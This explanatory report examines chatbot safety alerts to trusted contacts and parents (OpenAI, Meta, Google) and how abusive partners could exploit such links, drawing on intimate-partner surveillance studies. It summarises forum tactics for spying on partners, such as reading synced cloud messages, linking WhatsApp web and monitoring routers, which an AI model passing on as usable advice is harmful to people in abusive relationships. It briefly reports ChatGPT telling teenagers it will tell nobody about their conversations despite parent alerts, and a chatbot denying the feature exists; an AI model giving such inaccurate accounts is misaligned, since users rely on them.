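# Safety alerts sent to other people, and how coercive partners and relatives can misuse them

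## What is a third-party alert, and why can its recipient be a danger?

A third-party alert is a message that a service sends to someone other than the user because it judges that the user is at risk. Some AI chatbot services now send these alerts when a user writes about suicide or self-harm. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, first offered them to parents, who could be alerted to acute distress in a linked teenager's account. In May 2026 it extended the alerts to adult users, who can name a friend, relative or caregiver for the company to notify (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026).

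Suppose a woman's husband reads her messages, decides whom she may see and threatens her when she objects. Months ago he told her to name him as her contact, and she did. One night she tells the chatbot that she wants to die and that he is the reason. Software flags the conversation, a trained reviewer agrees that the danger looks serious, and her husband gets an alert on his phone. In the sample alert in OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the company names the user, tells the contact that she "discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern", and suggests that he reach out to her. The alert doesn't include the conversation, but he knows her passcode and may be able to read it on her phone.

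The case is invented, but its alert follows the steps that OpenAI describes. The company's overview describes no separate process for when the contact is the cause of the user's distress.

The husband is the recipient, the person who gets the alert. An alert link is the standing connection between him and his wife's account, through which the service can send him alerts. OpenAI says serious safety situations are rare, so most links will probably never carry an alert. Even if a link is never used, the recipient knows from it that he will be told if his wife writes certain things.

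Third-party alerts existed before chatbots. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (Levy and Schneier, 2020) describes Bark, an app that alerts parents when its algorithms find signs of depression in a child's texts and social media posts. It also describes Soberlink, a breathalyser that courts sometimes order for a parent with a history of alcoholism. If that parent fails a test, the other parent gets a text saying that a visit with the children would be unsafe. Chatbot conversations may contain things that the user has told nobody else, whereas Bark scans messages that a child has sent or posted for other people.

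### Who receives the alert

A service could alert a contact whom the user chose, a parent, a professional or helpline, or the police and other emergency services. The discussion below mainly concerns ChatGPT's alerts, which go to chosen contacts and to parents. These are the people most likely to live with the user, know her passwords and pay her phone bill. They get a link to expert guidance on difficult conversations, but nobody otherwise prepares them for the news or checks what they do with it. A helpline counsellor usually has no power over the caller's life. Police officers have power over the person they visit and can misuse it, but they act under rules and leave records, so the dangers differ from those inside a family.

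A helpline number on the screen is not a third-party alert, because the user decides whether to call. ChatGPT shows such numbers as well.

In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) wrote of OpenAI's feature that a guardian who monitors a user could "even be the perpetrator of harm", and suggested crisis hotlines and youth-serving nonprofits as another route. They based this on their own reasoning about the design and had not studied alerts. In interviews in 2025, they showed 19 social workers, therapists and other practitioners in the United States synthetic exchanges between chatbots and young people in trouble. Some practitioners objected when the chatbot sent a child to a parent. One, discussing a child without enough food, said that the advice assumed a trustworthy parent, and that a parent struggling with addiction might take the request badly. Another warned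 that telling parents about a teenage pregnancy could endanger the girl's life in some communities. Practitioners disagreed about advice that a child talk to their mother, which one thought could be very dangerous and another endorsed.

### Coercive control and the technology of the home

Coercive control is a pattern of monitoring, threats, isolation and punishment by which one person dominates another. In *Coercive Control*, Evan Stark drew on court records and interviews to describe how men regulate what their partners eat, wear and say, and how they work. He called this a crime against liberty and argued that picturing domestic abuse as a series of assaults, as many people do, misses most of what happens.

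English guidance also focuses on a pattern of behaviour. *Controlling or Coercive Behaviour* (2025), part of Hertfordshire's Safeguarding Adults Practice Guidance, defines the behaviour as intentional and as a way for one adult to exercise power over another, and notes that it can be a crime. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Controlling or Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship* tells prosecutors to consider the cumulative effect of a suspect's conduct, and whether it made the victim fear violence or caused alarm or distress serious enough to disrupt their daily life. Examples include cutting a person off from friends and family, monitoring their time, and watching them through online communication tools or spyware.

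An alert therefore means different things in different homes. A message that encourages a husband to check on his wife is kind when read out of context. But if he already checks on her twenty times a day, it gives him a reason to do so again, with a company's backing.

Much of this control now happens through phones and household devices. Technology-facilitated abuse is the use of phones, accounts, apps or devices to monitor, harass or control someone. *Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers* (Khandkar, Turk and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement in which one person sets up the router, doorbell camera and smart speaker, and can then observe a partner's internet traffic or listen to conversations recorded while he was out. The partner may have no way to ask anyone outside the home for help without his noticing. A chatbot on her own phone can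 seem to offer one, but if it is set up to alert him, it may not be safe either.

Levy and Schneier cite a 2014 survey by the American broadcaster NPR in which 85% of domestic violence shelters had worked with survivors whose stalkers used GPS, and 75% had helped survivors of remote eavesdropping. These are percentages of shelters, so they show that such surveillance is widespread but don't measure the share of victims affected.

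### The stranger and the insider

Ordinary security is designed to stop a stranger who attacks from somewhere else, knows little about the victim, wants money or data, and moves on when an account is hard to open. Passwords, security questions and codes sent to a phone all work fairly well against this kind of attacker.

Security research has often overlooked domestic abusers. Levy and Schneier cite a review of 40 academic analyses of smart-home security that covered 29 kinds of attacker and 100 kinds of threat but almost entirely omitted domestic abusers. Rosanna Bellini, who studies how abusive partners use technology, similarly criticises defences against phishing and fraud because their designers had financially motivated attackers in mind. *Abusing the Internet of Medical Things* (2026) extends this criticism to connected medical devices, where researchers often imagine a hacker group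 attacking healthcare infrastructure and overlook partners who live with the patient.

That partner is a coercive insider, meaning an abuser who is close to the victim and has legitimate or forced access to her devices, accounts or daily life. He knows the answers to her security questions, such as her mother's maiden name and her first pet. He can read one-time codes on her phone's screen while it is locked, and he may own the phone. He also has more time than a stranger to guess a passcode. Schneier recalls that as a child he opened a four-digit padlock in his house by trying combinations one after another. Ten thousand combinations might deter a burglar, but Schneier had all day to try them.

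Unlike a stranger, an insider can also punish the victim for locking him out of an account. Freed, Palmer and colleagues (2018) report threats such as "give me your password or get out of my house" in *A Stalker's Paradise*, which draws on focus groups with 39 survivors of partner violence in New York City and interviews with 50 professionals who work with survivors. Levy and Schneier add that advocates sometimes advise victims not to cut off an abuser's digital access, because doing so can lead to worse abuse in other forms. Standard security advice, such as changing the password or opening a new account, can therefore put a victim in danger.

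Freed and colleagues called the attacker who recurred in these accounts a "UI-bound adversary", or interface-bound adversary. He needs no technical skill because he can use a product's ordinary screens and settings, logged in as the victim or as the owner of the family plan. *Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering for Intimate Partner Infiltration* (2025) considers the same kind of attacker and assumes that he knows the phone's password or has registered his own fingerprint on it. An attacker who receives alerts has even less to do, because the service sends him the information.

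Many of the products abusers use are dual-use tools, made for a legitimate purpose such as child safety but equally suited to surveillance. Freed and colleagues heard repeatedly of abusers who tracked partners with phone-finding and friend-finding apps. A third-party alert is also dual-use. A worried friend who receives one may come to help, but a controlling partner learns from the same message that his victim is at her weakest. Changing the wording alone will not prevent this misuse while preserving the alert's legitimate use. Levy and Schneier observe that care and suspicion can mix in the same act of monitoring, as when a husband wants to know when his wife will be home both so that he can start dinner and to make sure she has not gone near a certain man's house.

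### Consent under pressure

ChatGPT's alerts for adults depend on the user's consent. She chooses to enrol, picks the contact and can remove him. According to OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact*, she enrols by opening the settings, typing a name and an email address, ticking a consent box and saving. The service receives the same information whether she does this freely or with her husband standing over her. Levy and Schneier make the same point about websites in general, which very likely cannot detect that someone is logging in under threat of violence.

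The contact must also accept the invitation. This protects people who do not want the role, but a user's controlling husband may well want it. OpenAI's advice on choosing a contact does not rule him out either. It recommends someone the user knows well, has an ongoing relationship with and can usually reach, such as a family member or close friend, and he meets all of those conditions. He fails only the remaining one, that the user should trust him to respond with care, and she may not be free to reject him for that reason.

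A user may also stop consenting to a contact she once chose. In the New York study, 28 participants described victims who had shared their passwords while the relationship was good, to prove that their partners could trust them. A user might name her partner as a contact for the same reason and be afraid of him a year later. The link stays in place until someone removes it, and when a ChatGPT user removes a contact, OpenAI notifies that contact. Levy and Schneier warn that a change in privacy settings can be a dangerous "tell", a sign to the abuser that his partner no longer trusts him. The fact that a user hasn't removed a contact is therefore poor evidence that she still consents to the link.

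When the recipient is a parent or a carer with legal authority, the person entitled to consent on the user's behalf may also be the person who threatens her privacy. Levy and Schneier call the resulting protection circular.

Software that detects when an abuser is using a victim's device would not catch a coerced enrolment, because the victim is using the device herself. Freed and colleagues proposed systems that would use behaviour or context to tell the two users apart. *Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering for Intimate Partner Infiltration* pursues that idea with a tool that detects when someone other than the owner is operating a phone, though it does not infer that person's relationship to the owner or any malicious intent. A chatbot service may have evidence that a login page lacks, since the user may have written about her partner in the conversation. But a woman who expects him to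 read her phone has good reason not to mention him.

### An alert can save a life or expose someone to harm

The case for alerts is serious. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates, from data OpenAI released in autumn 2025, that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. Some of them tell nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) recounts the death of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but hid them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. Her parents had noticed her anxiety and sleeplessness but attributed them to a job search. She died before the feature existed, and nobody can know whether she would have enrolled or whether an alert would have changed anything, but it would at least have told her parents something they did not know.

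People who live with suicidal thoughts have asked for something similar. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide-prevention nonprofit, told NPR that members of its peer support groups wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, saw value in another opportunity for human connection but doubted that a chatbot could replace a trained clinician in helping a patient decide who the contacts should be. Her doubt is especially relevant to abuse, because a clinician at least has a chance to ask about the partner before the patient lists him as a contact.

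Clinicians also have a duty to break confidentiality when a patient is in imminent danger, and *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) leaves open whether AI should do the same. The comparison is imperfect because a clinician who knows the patient can decide that day whom to call, while an alert link notifies someone chosen in advance, perhaps months before and perhaps at that person's own insistence.

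Other people have judged that disclosure would make things worse. An attorney in the New York study described a client who put up with an abuser's harassment because she believed that reporting it would place her in more danger. An automatic alert can override that kind of judgement. But the woman whose husband receives the alert is at risk of suicide as well as from him. If the service withholds the message to protect her and alerts nobody else, she has only a helpline number on a phone that he can unlock.

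## How do the alerts in today's AI chatbots work?

The husband in the invented case received his alert through Trusted Contact, a feature for adults that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in May 2026. OpenAI and Meta also send alerts to parents about their teenagers. In all three systems, software searches conversations for signs of danger, people check most or all of what it finds, and the recipient gets a message. The systems differ in who chooses the recipient, whether the user gets a warning first, and what happens when the user or the recipient wants to leave.

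### Naming a contact

A ChatGPT user can name one adult as a contact for safety alerts. Both must be at least 18, or 19 in South Korea. OpenAI offers the feature in most countries, but only on personal accounts, not in company workspaces. The user gives the contact's email address and can add a phone number, which OpenAI strongly recommends.

ChatGPT then invites the contact by email, text message, WhatsApp or a message in the app. The contact doesn't need a ChatGPT account. They have a week to accept and can't receive alerts until they do. If they decline or don't answer, OpenAI asks the user to choose somebody else.

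The invitation explains the trusted contact's role and includes the user's name and email address so that the contact can get in touch. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact*, a help page for recipients, mentions a phone number as an alternative to the email address. From the invitation, the contact learns that she uses ChatGPT and can guess that she has thought about a future crisis, before she has written anything that would set off an alert.

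OpenAI suggests that the user talk to the contact privately beforehand, and offers sample wording. The two might agree, for example, that a phone call is the best way to check in. In its help pages of July and August 2026, OpenAI doesn't mention abuse in its advice on choosing a contact.

### From a conversation to an alert

Once the contact has accepted, OpenAI's software monitors the user's conversations for signs of danger. In May, OpenAI described the trigger as talk of self-harm that indicates a serious safety concern. By August, its help page referred to suicide instead. A user who writes about cutting herself but doesn't want to die fits the May wording but arguably not the August wording. The new wording alone doesn't show whether OpenAI also changed what the software looks for.

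When the software flags a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify her contact, encourages her to reach out to the contact herself, and suggests ways to begin. Unless the user gets this warning, OpenAI doesn't send the conversation to a human reviewer or notify the contact.

But she learns from the warning only that an alert is possible. OpenAI describes no button to cancel it and no later message about the reviewers' decision, so she may spend the evening not knowing whether her contact has been alerted. She could remove him as a contact at that point, but OpenAI doesn't explain whether this would stop an alert already under review.

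A small team of trained people then reviews the conversation, which OpenAI aims to finish within an hour. The reviewers can see what she wrote, but the contact cannot. Only the reviewers can notice, before an alert goes out, that she has described her contact as the cause of her distress.

If the reviewers judge that the danger may be serious, the contact gets the alert by email, text, WhatsApp or the app. The sample message asks him to reach out to her and says he isn't responsible for keeping her safe. It also warns that the system may have misread the conversation, and points him to emergency services or a helpline if he fears immediate danger.

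OpenAI gives contacts detailed advice, which is sensible if the contact wishes the user well. He should find a private moment, ask her plainly whether she is thinking of ending her life, and avoid guilt or judgement. If she doesn't want to talk and seems able to stay safe, he should respect that. If he can't reach her, he might ask another trusted person to check on her, which can spread the news beyond the one person she named.

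### Leaving Trusted Contact

A user can remove her alert contact in the settings, but OpenAI notifies him. For recipients who wonder why they were removed, the company lists possible reasons, including that they didn't meet the age requirement or that the user removed them. A 40-year-old husband can rule out the age requirement. The user therefore has no silent exit, meaning a way to end an alert link without the recipient learning that she ended it.

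OpenAI tells users who want to change a contact's phone number to remove the contact and add him again. The contact then has another week to accept.

A contact who wants to leave can do so more discreetly. OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact* explains that he can decline from the invitation. If he has already accepted, he has to write to OpenAI Support, and his removal can take up to a week. In both cases the user learns only that he is unable to be her contact at this time, which could also mean that he never answered the invitation. He can decide whether to tell her more.

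This presumably spares people the discomfort of openly refusing someone who may be suicidal. OpenAI has therefore already written a message that hides one person's decision from the other, but it sends that message only to users. A contact who actively declines is also protected from further invitations by the same user. A user who removes a contact has no similar protection, because she can add him again the same day and he can pressure her to do it.

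### How hard is it to find?

Trusted Contact helps only people who have set it up in advance, so in September 2026 NPR tested how a user would learn that it exists. The reporter, Rhitu Chatterjee, already used ChatGPT but had never received a message about the feature, and neither had her editor or several other users. Her colleague Megan Lim then opened the app for the first time, created an account and chose a voice for the chatbot, without seeing any mention of Trusted Contact. When Lim asked about it, the chatbot replied that it saw no such feature and suggested that she was thinking of another app. It corrected itself after Chatterjee insisted.

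This was an informal test with one new account. Lim also seems to have been talking to the chatbot aloud, and OpenAI told NPR that the feature doesn't yet work in voice conversations. That may explain the wrong answer, but not why the sign-up process left the feature out. OpenAI tells users on its help page that they can ask ChatGPT about their contact's status, so the company evidently expects the chatbot to be able to answer questions about the feature.

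OpenAI says ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up a contact when someone types about suicidal thoughts and serious distress. That could be too late to help with that crisis, because the contact still has to see and accept the invitation. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to all users before any emergency. Ursula Whiteside tried the set-up and found it simple, but thought it might be harder for someone very upset. Jennifer Lockman expected people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts to be more reluctant to enrol at a chatbot's suggestion. She said that people who are seriously thinking about suicide believe they are a burden on others.

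OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. Outsiders can't tell from this how many users have named a contact or how many chose a partner or relative.

### ChatGPT's alerts to parents

OpenAI began alerting parents on 29 September 2025, seven months before it launched Trusted Contact. To link their accounts, either the parent or the teenager sends an invitation and the other accepts it. A parent can link to several teenagers, but a teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time. If the parents have separated, only one of them gets the alerts, and switching to the other means ending the existing link.

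Besides alerts, the link gives a parent control over settings that the teenager can see but not change, according to the late October 2026 version of OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. The parent can turn off voice conversations, image generation or the chatbot's memory, and can set quiet hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT. A trusted contact has no such control over an adult's account. Parents can't read the teenager's conversations, and OpenAI Support won't give them transcripts.

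Alerts are on by default once the accounts are linked. At first they concerned self-harm. In OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), the company explained that trained people would review what its software detected and that parents would hear from it if there were signs of acute distress. OpenAI has since widened the alerts twice:

- In July 2026, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*, it announced that it would also tell parents when it removed a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence.
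- In August it added signs of disordered eating, as part of a package of settings and protections called ChatGPT for Teens.

Parents can now receive alerts about a possible eating disorder or an account ban, as well as about suicidal thoughts. Trained reviewers assess concerns about self-harm and eating before an alert goes out, but the process for banned accounts may differ. The alert names the type of concern and may include support resources.

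OpenAI accepted from the start that some alerts would be false alarms, but argued that alerting a parent who can step in is better than staying silent. It was also working out when to contact the police or other emergency services, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and couldn't reach a parent.

Adults get a warning before anyone reviews their conversation. OpenAI describes no such warning for teenagers, though a teenager who has accepted the link can see the parent's name in the settings. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) quotes Robbie Torney of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, which tested the alerts, as saying that ChatGPT will tell a teenager that "it's not going to tell anybody about your conversations".

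The parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, which stops the alerts. If the teenager unlinks them, OpenAI tells the parent. The link also ends when ChatGPT identifies the account holder as 18 or over, and both people get a notice. The parent can then send a new invitation, but the account holder has to accept it.

### Do the parent alerts arrive?

In October 2026, Common Sense Media's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, published a test called *ChatGPT for Teens*. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts with teenage ages and linked each one to a parent account. They then posed as one of four invented teenagers in crisis, in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. Every conversation included explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but none produced an alert.

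Amara, one of the invented teenagers, was 14. Her mother had died and she lived with her abusive father. The testers' messages included "If you contact my dad he will def kill me right now." The institute treated the lack of an alert as a failure for all four characters, but in Amara's case a working system would presumably have alerted her father.

Alerts did arrive in the institute's broader testing, which went on for weeks:

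| | Before ChatGPT for Teens | After ChatGPT for Teens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent from one linked account | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that psychiatrists had judged to warrant a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts received | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | Three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message | Within an hour of testing on the topic |

The two later alerts didn't show when the conversation took place. Neither was repeated, although the testers kept writing about the same subjects.

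The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager writes, but the evidence is suggestive at best. After reading a draft, OpenAI explained that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can be sent, and some of the new accounts hadn't been linked that long. The institute replied that others had been linked long enough, and stood by its interpretation. OpenAI also objected that much of the testing came before the full launch of its family controls.

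The four alerts for 792 serious prompts can't be read as a miss rate, because the psychiatrists judged whether a prompt called for a crisis resource such as a hotline, not whether a parent should be told, and one alert can reasonably cover many messages. Still, the test gives parents good reason not to assume that all is well when they receive no alert. The institute discloses in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* that it receives money from industry, including from makers of products it evaluates, and says that it keeps full editorial independence.

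OpenAI defended the delay after accounts are linked, saying the time was for identity checks. A representative asked Tech Times UK's readers to imagine the company connecting a teenager to the wrong parent "or even worse, a bad actor". So the company has considered dangerous adults, at least those who pose as a parent. Identity checks can stop an impostor, but they don't show how a real parent treats the child. The representative added that OpenAI had committed to sending alerts in less than an hour once accounts were linked.

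### Meta AI

In July 2026 Meta began alerting parents who use Instagram's supervision tools when their teenager's conversation with its chatbot, Meta AI, suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. The alerts started in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and Meta planned to offer them worldwide by the end of the year. Meta already alerted these parents if their teenager repeatedly searched Instagram for terms related to suicide or self-harm within a short time. In a chat, a clear reference to hurting oneself can be enough to trigger an alert, even if it is subtle.

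Meta built a separate AI system to find these conversations, and people review every chat it flags before an alert goes out. Meta says it is doing this review while it improves its detection, so the review may not be permanent. If the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta alerts the parent anyway. It concedes that some parents will get alerts without real cause for concern, but calls this the right starting point. In a home where a parent might react dangerously to the news, a false alarm could put a teenager who was never suicidal at risk.

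Meta does not mention warning the teenager before it sends an alert. Its chatbot directs teenagers at risk to helplines and encourages them to talk to a parent or another trusted adult, such as a counsellor. Teenagers who follow that advice can choose which adult to tell, but the alert goes to the parent who supervises the account.

The company is also building a way to contact emergency services when an adult or a teenager seems at imminent risk of suicide. It already contacts them about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals in the year before the announcement. OpenAI separately refers cases to the police, and made more than 200 of these referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026).

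### The three designs compared

The table follows the companies' own descriptions from May to October 2026.

| | Trusted Contact (ChatGPT, adults) | Parental controls (ChatGPT, teenagers) | Parent alerts (Meta AI, teenagers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the recipient | The user names one adult, who must accept within a week | Parent or teenager sends an invitation and the other accepts; one parent at a time | No separate choice: the alert goes to the parent who supervises the teenager on Instagram |
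| Trigger | Talk of suicide that indicates a serious safety concern | A serious self-harm concern, signs of disordered eating, or removal of the account over violence | Signs of suicide or self-harm, even if the intent is ambiguous |
| Review | Trained people review every case; target of under an hour | Trained people review self-harm and eating concerns; the process for removed accounts may differ | People review every flagged chat |
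| Warning to the user | Yes, before the review | None described | None described |
| Content | Name, general reason, request to check in and guidance; no transcript | Name, type of concern, any removal of the account and support resources; no transcript | Notice of possible risk and expert resources; Meta's announcement includes no sample |
| Exit | The user can remove the contact, who is told; a contact can leave, and the user gets a neutral message | Either side can unlink; the parent is told if the teenager does; the link ends at 18 | Meta's announcement doesn't cover it |

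Adults have more control over these alerts than teenagers do. Adults choose the recipient and get a warning. Meta gives teenagers neither, and ChatGPT only lets them decide whether to accept the link. ChatGPT notifies the recipient if an adult or a teenager later leaves the link.

### Google and other services

Google's chatbot, Gemini, had no parent alerts in early November 2026, but the company appeared to be building them. Schenck and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*, found the text of a banner for the child's screen in the code of Google's Android app. The banner tells the child that safety notifications are on and that a parent will hear about chats "related to hurting yourself". They found nothing showing what the parent would see, and features in unfinished code don't always reach the public.

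Such a banner would inform a child before any crisis, unlike ChatGPT's warning to adults or a notice sent after the fact. It wouldn't tell the child that a particular conversation had set off an alert. Schenck and AssembleDebug also wondered whether it would stop teenagers from mentioning their troubles to Gemini, leaving parents knowing even less.

Some smaller services phone a parent or guardian rather than only sending a written message. When the Youth AI Safety Institute evaluated AI mental health apps made for teenagers, explicit disclosures like those in its ChatGPT test led to a call within 15 minutes. A call lets the service hear how the parent reacts, but it leaves the teenager very little time to prepare for that reaction.

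## How have abusers used linked accounts and family safety tools?

Chatbot alerts are too new for researchers to have learned much about their misuse, but families have linked their accounts in other ways for years. They share phone plans, sync their tablets to one cloud account and install apps that show where everyone is. Like an alert link, each of these keeps passing information from one person to another after someone sets it up. To study how abusers exploit such connections, researchers have read what would-be spies tell one another, interviewed survivors and the people who help them, and examined survivors' phones.

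### What people on infidelity forums advise

Victims often can't tell how a partner found something out, so *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (Tseng, Bellini and colleagues, 2020) examines what potential attackers write. The team collected nearly 19,000 threads from five public English-language forums where people discussed monitoring a partner. They set aside two forums that consisted almost entirely of spyware advertisements. The other three were for people worried about infidelity: one about investigative equipment, one about detecting deception, and a Reddit support group with about 80,000 subscribers.

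Three researchers divided up 750 threads, 250 chosen at random from each of these forums. They counted a thread as relevant if it discussed an intent to invade a partner's privacy and described using technology to do it. Of the 750 threads, 370 qualified, and the share ranged from 78% of those sampled on the equipment forum to 18% on Reddit.

Many people had come for comfort or advice, and some said a therapist had recommended the forum. In about a third of the relevant threads, other members encouraged them to start spying or to spy more. One person began by writing that they couldn't believe what their relationship had come to. An hour later, another member suggested putting a voice-activated recorder in the partner's car, installing spyware on his computer and searching his emails. Such encouragement was about as common on the Reddit support group as on the forums for catching cheating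 partners. In a handful of threads, members argued against spying, warning that it would destroy trust or could lead to a criminal record.

Tseng and colleagues sorted the advice into four classes:

| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Tools that need physical access | Spyware that records the screen or keystrokes, software that recovers deleted texts, GPS trackers, hidden recorders |
| Tools that don't need physical access | Shared phone plans, shared cloud accounts, monitoring of the home's internet router, directories that match phone numbers to names |
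| Coercion and trickery | Watching a partner type a password, pressing a sleeping partner's thumb to a phone, fake social media profiles, demands for total access |
| Paid help | Private investigators |

An alert link most resembles the shared plans and cloud accounts, because the recipient needs neither the user's phone nor her password.

People who wanted to spy on a partner often checked the phone bill first, since it lists calls and texts. The bill usually leaves out the content of messages, so forum members explained how to get more information from the phone company. One described arranging a monthly spreadsheet of all call activity. Another, who was about to choose a new phone company, asked which was best for monitoring a partner and said that AT&T's family-locating service had already helped to prove an affair. One of the forum's most prolific members recommended staying with AT&T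 for its online records and good GPS.

Cloud accounts could reveal the messages themselves. Members advised anyone with a partner's Apple ID and password to read the partner's messages and photos in a web browser. One woman on Reddit didn't need a password, because the family iPad already synced to her partner's account and showed his messages. Other members recommended Apple's Find My Friends or the location history in Google Maps. One member explained how to connect a partner's WhatsApp to a web browser while the partner slept, which took about a minute and gave continuing access.

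A drop in activity on a linked account could also be revealing. Several people noticed fewer texts on the phone bill, concluded that their partner had switched to a service the bill didn't itemise, and went looking there.

One member with a background in software used the home router to monitor every website their partner visited. The member also set up a warning that appeared when the partner tried to open a blocked site, and reported that people confess a great deal once they believe you have a detailed history of their actions, "even if you don't". Someone who receives an alert that leaves out the conversation could bluff in the same way, because they know the subject and can pretend to know the rest.

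### Access that the abuser sets up

Survivors and professionals in New York described many of the same products to Freed and colleagues in a 2018 study. Of the 89 participants, 27 described abusers who controlled victims' accounts, often through a shared phone plan, and 20 described abusers who had bought the victims' devices. One woman's husband had given her a phone registered in his name. When she tried to change the registration, the phone company refused because he was the owner.

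When survivors accepted a phone or joined a plan, they hadn't understood how much the abuser would be able to see. One had only just learned that someone else might be able to listen to her voicemail. Forty-seven reports involved abusers who tracked victims through location services, and many survivors hadn't known this was possible. A case manager described an abuser who tracked a woman's phone to the case manager's workplace and kicked in the front door.

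The person who pays for a phone can threaten to take it away. Professionals often advise survivors to buy a new device, but many survivors depend on the abuser for money. One case worker had seen abusers make victims obey by threatening to disconnect their phones. The threat worked because the victims needed the number to stay in touch with relatives and couldn't afford another phone.

Automatic notices can also lead to harassment, even when they don't reveal anything a survivor has written. WhatsApp tells the sender when the other person has read a message, and some survivors didn't know how to turn this off. One abuser used the notices to prove that a survivor was ignoring him, which led to more harassment.

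### What clinics found on survivors' phones

Spyware is prominent in survivors' fears and in the advice they get. Wilson (2021) wrote in *Technology-Facilitated Intimate Partner Abuse* that shelters tell new arrivals to turn off their phones because the abuser has probably installed spyware. In the 2018 interviews, 15 participants suspected spyware, but the researchers heard of only three confirmed cases.

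For *Clinical Computer Security for Victims of Intimate Partner Violence* (2019), Havron, Freed and colleagues ran a clinic that checked survivors' devices at New York's Family Justice Centers, which bring together legal, housing and other services for survivors. Social workers and other professionals referred 44 clients, who brought 105 devices. A technologist asked each client about passwords, phone plans and children's devices, and drew a map of who was connected to what. The technologist also checked the settings by hand and scanned most of the phones and tablets for dangerous apps.

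The clinic found problems for 23 of the 44 clients, some of whom had more than one:

- Fourteen used passwords that the abuser knew or could guess.
- Twelve had accounts that showed access by devices they didn't recognise or that belonged to the abuser.
- Four still shared a phone plan with the abuser or had one that he paid for.
- Three had possible spyware.

Most of the problems therefore involved ordinary accounts and settings. One compromised account could expose others. Three clients kept lists of all their passwords in files that synced to a compromised iCloud account, and several emailed new passwords to themselves through accounts that the abuser may have been reading. Another client's abuser had given her a tablet and insisted that she log in to her accounts on it. The scan showed that somebody had removed the tablet's built-in restrictions, which would allow more powerful spyware.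 She decided to stop using it.

The clinic may have underestimated how common spyware was. All but one of the clients had left the abuser, and most had since replaced or reset their devices, which would usually remove spyware. The team also couldn't prove that the abusers had used the weaknesses it found. A guessable password is a plausible explanation for how an abuser knew too much, but it doesn't rule out others. For two clients, the team found no explanation.

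### Access as proof of love

Some forum members recommended asking for access in a way that made refusal look like guilt. One advised a man to tell his wife he needed her iCloud password to check something and, if she refused, to say that he loved her but would take that as a sign she was cheating. People often presented such demands as a way to repair a marriage after an affair, yet some partners were still giving total access months or years later.

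An abuser could use the same tactic to become someone's safety contact, and the request would sound more caring than a demand for a password. The name of OpenAI's feature might even help the abuser, because a user who declines to make her husband her "trusted contact" seems to be saying she doesn't trust him.

People in ordinary relationships feel a milder form of this pressure. Amirkhani, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Talking about privacy always feels like opening a can of worms*, interviewed 20 people in everyday, non-abusive relationships about how they and their partners handled privacy on their phones. They often avoided the subject on purpose. Some thought intimate partners shouldn't need privacy or assumed the other person would respect unspoken limits. Others stayed silent to show trust or avoid a quarrel, or because their culture discouraged such talk.

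Amirkhani and colleagues also found that people guarded financial data closely but worried little about streaming accounts, and that these priorities changed as a relationship went on. Phones are poorly suited to these differences, because anyone who has the password can usually open everything.

If couples rarely discuss access, they may never revisit an alert link after setting it up.

### Tools offered as protection

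Few products that abusers use are marketed as spyware. One forum member recommended hiding a GPS tracker in a partner's purse or car and added, "People track autistic kids and animals with them." Others vouched for screen recorders because companies install them on employees' computers. They also recommended parental control apps and advised on which features were worth paying for and how to deal with customer service.

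In *The Spyware Used in Intimate Partner Violence* (2018), Chatterjee and colleagues set out to identify the apps abusers use. *Comparing User Perceptions of Anti Stalkerware Apps with the Technical Reality* (2022) reports that they found both explicit spyware and less obvious dual-use apps. According to Tseng and colleagues, Chatterjee's team also found blogs, videos and question-and-answer sites that help people spy on a partner. Havron and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that existing detection tools miss much of this software. In *A Global Survey of Android Dual-Use Applications Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (2022), Almansoori, Gallardo and colleagues explain that dual-use apps remain easy to get because app stores carry them for their legitimate uses, such as locating children.

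The clinic's scans show why a ban or a warning label would be a crude remedy for dual-use apps. The scans flagged 61 of them, mostly for finding phones or monitoring children, and the clients recognised all but one. That one could turn a phone into a home surveillance camera with motion detection. The client hadn't installed it, and its purchase date was from when she lived with her abuser. For the other 60, the app's presence on the phone did not in itself indicate abuse, so the technologist had to ask who had installed it and who could see what it collected.

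Some monitoring tools are triggered by an event, as third-party alerts are. *Thwart Me If You Can* (2025) examined about 8,400 Android stalkerware apps, which are apps for secretly monitoring someone's phone. About 91% could track location. Roughly 12% could also detect when the person entered or left a chosen area, so an abuser could set a boundary once instead of constantly checking a map. Parents use the same function to learn that a child has reached school. These figures describe what the apps can do, not how many people use them or how often.

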